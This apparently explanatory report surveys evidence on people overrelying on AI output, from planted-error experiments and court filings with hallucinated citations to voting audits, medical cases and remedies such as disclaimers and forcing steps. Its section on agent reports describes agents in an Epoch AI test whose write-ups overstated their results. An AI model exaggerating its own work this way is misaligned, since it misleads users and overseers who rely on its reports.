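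For the ranking, the chatbot defended a wrong order, and Liu and colleagues compared each person's score with and without its help. The summary had 11 planted errors and the trip had 20, so there they counted how many survived in the final text. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar ones with software, and looked for groups whose members relied unusually much or little on the chatbot. They found five patterns:

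| Behaviour | Task | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | Five or six copy or paste actions a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three, sometimes edited afterwards |
| Starting | Summary and trip | No comparable pattern | Reading the task closely before turning to the chatbot |
| Consulting | Ranking | Returning to the chatbot for each item | Reading its answer once, then ranking alone |
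| Editing | Summary | Quick scrolling, then pasting a long block | Changing particular words and phrases |
| Doubting | Ranking | A long pause, a follow-up question, then acceptance | No comparable pattern |

In the last pattern, which appeared in only nine people, participants suspected an error and raised their doubts with the chatbot that had made it. One objected that there is no air on the moon. Another argued with the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". Liu and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to stand by its errors. A sycophantic model might have backed down, but it would also back down when it was right. Asking a model whether it is sure helps only if it backs down more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

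These patterns cannot yet be used to detect overreliance, and Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model. The software produced 154 groups, of which 54 passed two tests of consistency, and 18 of those had clearly high or low overreliance. One test required a group's average score to come within 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the average for similar recordings that the researchers had held back. Because they discarded the groups that failed, the remaining ones were bound to look fairly predictive. Copying whole paragraphs may also be a sensible response to a 15-minute limit, and it does no harm when the paragraphs are right.

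### Does better accuracy make errors more dangerous?

Altman told the Senate in 2023 that users might think less critically as models improved. Simple arithmetic shows when that would matter. If every check finds the error and people check without knowing which answers are wrong, the number of errors that slip through is

slips = N(1 − a)(1 − v)

where N is the number of answers, *a* the model's accuracy and *v* the share of answers that people check.

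| | Answers | Accuracy | Share checked | Errors made | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1,000 | 90% | 70% | 100 | 30 |
| Better model | 1,000 | 98% | 10% | 20 | 18 |
| Better model, five times the use | 5,000 | 98% | 10% | 100 | 90 |

With the better model, each error is three times as likely to get past the user, as Altman feared, but the model makes so few errors that the total number getting past still falls. It would fall even if people stopped checking entirely, because the model makes only 20 errors and 30 got past before. With a smaller improvement, to a model that is right 95% of the time, the total would rise above 30 if people checked less than 40% of the answers.

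If people ask the better model more than about 1,670 questions for every 1,000 they used to ask, more errors go unnoticed in total. They also get far more right answers, 4,900 instead of 900 in the table, so they are not necessarily worse off. That depends on what the additional questions are about. If people start trusting the model on their medicines because it did so well on their emails, the 18 errors could easily do more damage than the earlier 30.

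Assuming that every check succeeds makes the old habits look better than they were. If a check finds only half of the errors, 65 go undetected with the weaker model and 19 with the better one, so people lose less by checking less. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Ibrahim and colleagues expect this because the output of more capable models looks more convincing even when it is wrong.

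Altman's forecast about people's habits may therefore be right even if better models are no more dangerous per question. The main uncertainty is how fast people's checking will decline and which tasks they will give to models next. The experiments with planted errors can't resolve this, because participants use a model for only an hour or two and the researchers fix its accuracy.

### Reports from agents

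An AI agent may work on a task for hours, for example by running programs and searching the web, and then usually gives the user a report. A user who asks a chatbot a question can judge the answer itself, but an agent's report describes work that the user did not watch. If the work is wrong or the report misdescribes it, even a careful reader may not notice.

Users are more likely to accept an error when a report is long. If a report makes 40 separate claims and each is 98% likely to be right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. A user who accepts or rejects the report as a whole will usually accept it, because most of it is good.

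Agents can also overstate what they achieved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. They ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best agent achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The agents' write-ups made their results sound better than they were.

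Epoch AI could see the exaggeration because it had a measured score to compare with the text, which a manager who commissions a market analysis doesn't have. One test on one research problem can't show how often agents overstate their results in ordinary work, but it shows that the claims in a report are poor evidence that the report is accurate.

It can take an expert to judge a model's work properly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. They did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, partly because they misjudged what would count as publishable research. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected the agents' papers. Few users know as much about the tasks they give a model as those researchers knew about these questions.

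The work of newer models still needs review. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's overall capability index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. They work at METR, which evaluates models professionally, and an ordinary user has fewer resources than they do for deciding how far to trust an agent.

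Checking is still worthwhile only when it takes less time than it is expected to save, though both amounts are larger here. If reviewing a report properly takes a specialist two days and the chance of a serious error is 10%, the review is worthwhile only if that error would waste more than 20 days of work. In many tasks an error would waste less than that, and users will reasonably accept the report unchecked. Some work takes much less effort to check. Users can run a program against tests that someone else wrote, and software can verify each step of a formal proof. But a program can pass its tests without solving the right problem, so the user still has to judge whether it does.

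## Harm recorded where model output was not checked

Researchers who plant errors in an experiment know which answers are wrong, but outside the laboratory someone has to notice an error, trace it to a model and write it down. Courts do this best, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every citation and judges publish their decisions. In most other fields, the evidence consists of single cases, or of tests that count wrong answers but don't track what people did with them.

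### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually citations of cases that do not exist. He leaves out mere accusations, with a few exceptions of his choosing, according to his *AI Hallucination Cases*. According to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Charlotin finds the decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software, and covers the United States best because its court records are more accessible.

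Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, some 90% of them written that year. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334. But new cases may be getting rarer. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

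Part of this decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. The database held only about 712 in December, so roughly 25% of the older decisions were added after that. If a similar share of the latest decisions is still missing, the third quarter's total could end up close to the first quarter's.

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Penalties vary widely. When a man without a lawyer cited fictitious authorities in Western Australia in 2023, the court dismissed his appeal but did not fine him. More recently, a US federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our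 Collective Character'*.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had filed it too late. Mata's lawyers, whose research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, asked ChatGPT for precedents. Their reply to the court cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When Avianca's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, Mata's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

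In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to their client, Mata, and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them for defending the cases as well as for citing them. Castel dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late, so it is unclear whether the invented citations harmed him. They did waste the time of the court and Avianca's lawyers, which is the harm judges complain about most often.

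Some newer court filings cite real cases but describe them falsely. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with AI without checking the citations. The corrected version he filed removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. According to Brinsa, the lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which already had rules on using AI and had given training to over 200 of its staff. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally.

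A program that checks only whether a cited case exists would have missed this error. The falling number of recorded cases may therefore partly reflect mistakes that are harder to catch. Court orders, ethics opinions and training courses have not stopped lawyers from filing unchecked AI text either, as Pfefferkorn notes in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*

Nobody knows what share of all filings contain invented citations. Sobel, Liu and Park (2026) tried to measure it in *A Typology of Typos*, using millions of filings from 2015 to 2025, and found no spike in citations that don't lead to a case. One reason they give is that people also make mistakes when they cite cases. A few thousand invented citations could easily go unnoticed among ordinary typing mistakes. This suggests that invented citations are still a small part of all citation errors, but it doesn't show how many there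 are.

Case counts depend on what the counter includes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. The barrister Matthew Lee also counts suspected cases, and his UK list had reached 100 by October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

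In one of the Bureau's 25 cases, which involved no invented law, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in an assault case and asked for a victim statement that would achieve the highest possible sentence. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said no officer should ever prepare a statement this way.

### Consultants and scientists

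In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. The report cost about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a constitutional lawyer he knew with a book she had never written, on a subject outside her field. He also found other references to nonexistent works and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

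Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, which cut the reference list from 141 sources to 127 and disclosed that the team had used a GPT-4o model. The firm also repaid the last instalment of its fee. The government department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but the references were supposed to let readers check the findings, and some of the cited works did not exist. Neither Deloitte nor the department noticed this before publication. An outsider found the problem because he happened to know the work of one of the supposed authors.

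In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) reported that a KPMG publication about AI was full of hallucinations. Cases like this reach the news when someone checks the report, so the known cases can't show how common the problem is.

Scientific papers offer a better measure, because researchers can check their references in bulk. Yin (2026, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. References to non-existent works rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and Yin conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. The problem was worst in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career researchers.

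A fake reference is unusually direct evidence of overreliance because it proves that an author did not check it, though the paper's results may still be correct. The main damage may come later, if other researchers or models copy the reference and it begins to look established.

### Voting and news

Testers check the voting information chatbots give by asking questions a voter might ask and comparing the answers with official sources. In October 2026 the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, and NPR reported the results in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were wrong or outdated. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), 5.9% of answers contained an error that could mislead a voter,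 for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that the testers had sent some questions through the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar. It made that comparison internally, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right. Voters mostly use the website or the app, so if Anthropic is right, the test overstates how often Claude misleads them.

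Other tests have produced very different rates. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries about topics such as registration, polling places and candidates. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI test that also covered politics more broadly.

| Test | When | Systems | Election answers with errors |
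|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | ChatGPT and Google AI | 8.2% and 6.9% |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT and Google AI | 0% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | Nearly 36% |
| Dewey Square Group | October 2026 | Seven chatbots and search tools | 13.9% |

The zero is weak evidence of accuracy. At least 79 of the 402 answers in that round were bare lists of links, with no claims that could be false, because Google had stopped writing summaries for many election questions. States United also did not count omissions as errors, though ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. The round covered three states, down from six in the first. Each of these rates depends on the questions asked and the definition of an error, so none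 is a general error rate for chatbots.

In the largest test of news answers, EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers given by the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. 45% of the answers had a significant problem, most often with sources, and 20% of all answers had a significant problem with accuracy. Problems were most common in answers about fast-moving events. Excluding sourcing, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

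The test asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Few ordinary users ask for this, and it may have added to the sourcing problems. The broadcasters also compete with AI companies for readers, and their own journalists rated the answers. In the BBC's part of the test, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second, which suggests fairly quick improvement. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, when the assistants that produced them were a year out of date, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

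These tests measure wrong answers, not reliance on them. A voter who reads the wrong deadline may check it on the state's website, or may already have registered. Few users seem to check much, though. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. But AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studied users and found little evidence that chatbots leave people less informed. People who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine.

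A voter who switches from chatbots to web search will not necessarily make fewer mistakes. In a test that Huo (2026) describes in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by foreign governments and did better at this than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

### Medical advice

In August 2025 doctors at the University of Washington described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online, and ate it for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate and stayed for three weeks. Bromide poisoning was common a century ago but is now rare, which probably helped this case get into a journal. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked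 an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it named bromide without warning them of the danger.

Such reports can show that harm is possible, but not how often it happens. State attorneys general have sued OpenAI, alleging further cases of dangerous medical advice, but no court has decided these lawsuits yet.

In a randomised experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what care to seek. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, and did no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Users often left out symptoms or failed to pick out the right suggestion when the model made it. The models dated from 2024 and the illnesses were hypothetical,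 but the experiment shows that people can misjudge a medical problem even when the model they use can identify the condition, and that accepting false statements is only one way this happens.

The best field evidence on clinicians is more encouraging. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant across 39,849 patient visits. The assistant checked the clinician's notes during the visit and flagged possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. The study did not find a clear improvement in patients' outcomes, and OpenAI had an interest in the result. The usual danger of an unchecked answer was also smaller because clinicians reached their own judgment before the model checked it.

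### Skills lost and gained

A correct answer can also do harm if it replaces practice the user needed. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment from Anthropic in which 52 software developers, most of them junior, learned an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The assistant had not made its group significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a developer needs to check what a model has written. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it do the work, but each developer chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to begin with.

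*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., October 2026) found a similar effect over a longer period in the classes of 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

Higher homework scores can hide a loss in learning. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 75 students learning to write proofs received early access to an AI support system and 78 received it later. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points. On a midterm exam without AI, the early group scored 2.47 points lower, though the uncertainty interval (−5.60 to 0.66) includes no effect.

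Other trials found gains. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Teachers used the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, which would lift an average student to about the 60th percentile. With a p-value of 0.029, the true gain could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly half a standard deviation. Google was testing its own product, but it had registered its plan in advance.

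The Sierra Leone result is consistent with other studies. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a test score gain of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and an average gain of 0.19 across 14 other studies. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built AI tools for problems in their own classes, and students learned more. The trial was too small to show which tools worked best.

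On average, then, AI access seems to help students learn, so access alone doesn't explain the losses. Students probably learn less when the model does the work the exercise was meant to make them do, and more when it explains or asks questions. Shen and Tamkin's results and the classroom use in Sierra Leone both fit this explanation. But Liu and co-authors also tested a tutor, so calling a tool a tutor doesn't guarantee that it helps students learn.

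People can also lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, and it involved image-recognition AI, not a language model. No comparable record exists yet for lawyers or programmers who have worked with language models for years.

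### How much harm, among how many users

Charlotin's 2,334 decisions come to about two for every million of the more than one billion people who use AI. That rate is a poor measure of overreliance, because most users never file anything in court and the database contains only errors that somebody caught and a judge wrote about. Yin's search found more than sixty times as many fake references in a single year of scientific papers. The two counts are not directly comparable, since one paper can contain several fake references, but the number of errors found clearly depends on how hard people look.

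A rate of harm per answer would need three separate quantities:

harm per answer = P(wrong) × P(acted on, if wrong) × P(harm, if acted on)

The election and news tests estimate how often models answer selected questions wrongly. Laboratory experiments estimate something close to how often people act on wrong answers, but mostly for puzzles and trivia. Only individual cases show how often acting on a wrong answer causes harm, so there is no estimate of that rate. If voters asked a million questions about voting logistics and 5.9% of the answers could mislead them, there would be 59,000 such answers. If voters acted on 80% of these, about the rate at which people followed a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles, they would act on about 47,000. If they acted on 10%, the number would be about 5,900. No one knows how many of those voters would lose their vote.

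AI companies could supply some of the missing data, because they can see how often people ask about a subject. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic told NPR that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September 2026. Similar figures for drug doses or legal citations would show how often people ask the kinds of questions the audits test. The companies would still not know what users did after the chat unless they asked them.

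## Ways to reduce overreliance

A remedy for overreliance should make people reject wrong answers without making them reject too many right ones. Most remedies make people reject more of both, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right.

### When less overreliance means worse results

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people hard questions with two possible answers each and showed them a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The last two columns below show how often people would be right overall with the experiment's model and with a model that is right 95% of the time, if they reacted to both in the same way.

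| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Total correct, model 50% right | Total correct, model 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| Links | 68.2% | 73.4% | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| Explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% | 51.5% | 77.1% |

If a company that shows both removes the explanations, its users accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Total accuracy rises by about one point with the weak model but falls by almost six with the strong one, because the strong model gives 19 right answers for every wrong one. Removing the explanations lowers total accuracy once the model is right more than 57% of the time.

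More generally, take a model with accuracy *a* and a remedy that makes people reject an extra share *x* of its wrong answers and *y* of its right ones. If accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the remedy is worthwhile when

k(1 − a)x > ay

A remedy for overreliance can lead users to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. If a model is 95% accurate and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the remedy helps only if the share of wrong answers it leads users to reject is more than 19 times the share of right answers it leads them to reject. If following a wrong drug dose does 20 times as much harm as ignoring good advice, the two shares only have to be about equal. The same remedy could therefore be sensible in a pharmacy and a nuisance in a quiz app. As models improve, a remedy has to become more selective to remain worth having.

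### Warnings and stated doubt

A general disclaimer appears under every answer, so it can't help people decide which answers to check. At best it makes them a little warier of all of them. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three remedies, including a reminder to verify GPT-4o's advice, on about 400 Americans. Participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities, then saw the advice, half of which was bad, and could change their answers.

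On the logic questions, people stuck to their own answer against bad advice 56% of the time with the reminder and 44% without it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. They did not take less of the good advice. On the estimates, the reminder did not significantly improve the balance between the two kinds of mistake. It did not make the final answers significantly more accurate on either task. Participants saw the reminder only a few times, so they had little chance to learn to ignore it.

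Disclaimers might even reassure people. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), some of the 52 participants took them as a sign of honesty. This is weak evidence, though. Participants who saw no disclaimer still rated a disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who saw one, so the ratings can't have measured much.

A model can instead express doubt about a particular answer. In a 2024 experiment, 404 Americans answered eight medical questions and could search the web. Most also had replies from an AI search engine that was wrong half the time. When half of the replies opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems", people got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% when none did. An impersonal version, "there is uncertainty", had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People without any AI got 74% right, so the first-person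 phrases offset most, but not all, of the accuracy lost by using the faulty AI.

The researchers placed the expressions of doubt at random, so they gave no clue about which answers were wrong. The doubts apparently helped by prompting people to check other sources. Participants said they used their own web search for 34% of the replies that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. Almost any reason to look elsewhere is useful when a model is wrong half the time, but if it were right 95% of the time, random doubts would mostly make people check correct answers.

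The exact wording of a model's confidence strongly affects whether people rely on its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". Stating doubt is therefore a powerful way to reduce overreliance if the model does it on the answers that deserve doubt.

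### Confidence as a number

Numerical confidence scores could be more precise than phrases, but they have not worked well so far. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The other groups saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the less probable words.

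Accuracy did not differ significantly with scores (62–65%) and without them (66%). Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step made people check less. They clicked a link for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Perhaps they felt that the answers had already been checked.

Another problem with shading words by probability is that a word's probability measures how predictable it is, not whether the statement is true. If "begins" and "starts" fit a sentence equally well, neither gets a high probability, even though they mean the same thing. A false date can get a high one. Still, the effect of shading seems to depend on the task. On the logic questions in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, similar shading made people more likely to keep their own answers when given bad advice, and perhaps also made them follow good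 advice less often.

Villavicencio and colleagues did not limit their experiment to answers with good confidence scores, because current models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The experiment shows what people do with the scores that models produce now, and better scores might help more.

### Explanations and evidence

An explanation can increase overreliance because a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer too. An explanation also gives people less reason to ask a follow-up question, which might expose the error. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people shown a wrong answer alone said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when the answer came with an explanation.

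Readers can spot some flaws without expert knowledge. People accepted 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Better models will presumably contradict themselves less often, so readers will lose this clue even when the answer is still wrong.

Links work differently because they lead to something the model did not write. On questions where the model was wrong, people who opened a link got 37% right, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked. When answers had no explanation, links added about 11 seconds to a question if the model was right and 30 seconds if it was wrong. The links in the study were real and mostly relevant. An invented citation, or a real page that doesn't support the claim,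 could make a wrong answer look better without helping the reader check it.

More people read the evidence when it is on the same screen. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment later included in Sun's thesis on varied explanations, submitted in July 2026. In it, 208 people reviewed an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong, and chose either to use each verdict or to do more research. Everyone could open two evidence documents beside the verdict. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, and a second got an explanation of the system's uncertainty, which pointed to passages that agreed or conflicted. The third got only the verdict and a certainty score.

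| Shown with the evidence | Wrong verdicts used | Right verdicts not used |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 39% | 24% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 32% | 29% |
| No explanation | 36% | 27% |

The differences in overreliance were not statistically significant, although participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than no explanation. People said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions. Participants without an explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%, against 55–57%).

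Warren and colleagues suggest that evidence may keep explanations from misleading people. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Participants could also choose "more research" without any extra work, whereas an editor with a deadline would have to find someone to do the research.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think about a question before they can accept a machine's answer. Medicine and aviation used such steps, including checklists, long before chatbots. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) applied them to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. The 199 participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and chose a replacement, with suggestions from a simulated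 AI that was right about 75% of the time.

When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice with an explanation followed it 64% of the time, and people who had to think first followed it 48% of the time. But accuracy over all the questions was nearly the same, at 56% and 57%. These averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right, which offset most of the gain on questions where it was wrong. Even people who had to think first got only 27% right when the AI was wrong, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

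In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to longer work. They had 214 people review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some people first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some both and some neither. Overreliance was lowest with the questions about assumptions and highest with the what-if questions. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that asking either kind of question is better than asking none. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, despite the higher overreliance.

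Forcing steps can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which such steps made people defer to machines more, and notes that physicians tire of alerts. Liu and colleagues therefore want software to intervene only when a user's behaviour suggests overreliance, while Ibrahim and colleagues call for friction at critical decisions. The second idea is more practical for now, because a program can recognise a question about a drug dose fairly easily, but no one can yet reliably detect overreliance from clicks and scrolling.

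### Whether friction drives users away

AI companies can object that if their chatbot hedges, delays or quizzes users, those users will switch to a competitor that just answers. Some evidence supports this. In the 2024 medical experiment, having the system express doubt in the first person lowered people's intention to use it from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. In the meal experiment, people who had to think first found the system more complex, though they weren't significantly less willing to use it. Participants who liked the system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that picks its design by user satisfaction could pick one that increases overreliance.

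People like links, so the objection does not apply to them. When a correct answer had no explanation, adding links raised people's rating of how far they could act on the answer from 2.56 to 4.90 out of 7.

None of these experiments measured whether users leave. Companies could find out by showing a remedy to a random share of their users, as Google did with its text watermark. Remedies may also be more disruptive when people are writing than when they are making single decisions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have tested most remedies on decisions, while people who write with AI want to work without interruption.

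People also use an AI less when they see it make more errors, according to a study in which 577 people made diagrams with an AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*). But a wrong line in a diagram is easy to see. If users rarely notice a chatbot's errors, its maker has little commercial reason to add friction that reveals them.

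### Better models or better interfaces

Halving a model's error rate prevents as many accepted errors as halving the overreliance rate, but the error rate seems easier to halve. Links cut the acceptance of wrong answers by about an eighth, and forcing steps by a quarter. A model that improves from 90% to 95% accuracy makes half as many errors, without leading users to reject good advice. Users may check its answers less, but they already accept about three-quarters of wrong answers, so even if they accepted all of them, they would accept fewer errors than before.

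A model can also make fewer errors by declining to answer. In September 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models on a set of hard factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered nearly everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. It gave 49 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and only two fewer right ones, a far better tradeoff than any of the interface changes achieved. Adam Kalai and his co-authors blamed the guessing on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Both models are now old, but newer ones still made many mistakes in the October 2026 test of voting answers.

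Better calibration would make stated doubt more useful. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. But a model that is right 90% of the time and attaches "90% sure" to every answer is also perfectly calibrated, and its users still don't know which answers to check, so a model's confidence must also be lower when it is wrong.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and its users have time to check 200. If they choose at random, they will find about 20 errors. If they check the 200 answers with the lowest confidence, they will find roughly 50, provided the model's probabilities are as informative as those Steyvers and colleagues measured.

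Users benefit only if the wording reflects this information. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimated the risk by multiplying how often a model is overconfident by how often people rely on confident wording. People did so 65% of the time on average, and the estimated risk for GPT-4o was nearly 10%. Developers can reduce overconfidence through training, and designers can try to reduce people's reliance on confident wording. Improving the model should come first, because scores and hedges work badly when the model's confidence is wrong.

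### Rules that require checking

Institutions can require people to check a model's output even when the software doesn't prompt them to. They can also make checking more worthwhile. For example, courts can fine lawyers who miss errors in the filings they sign, and a free database of cases makes checking cheaper.

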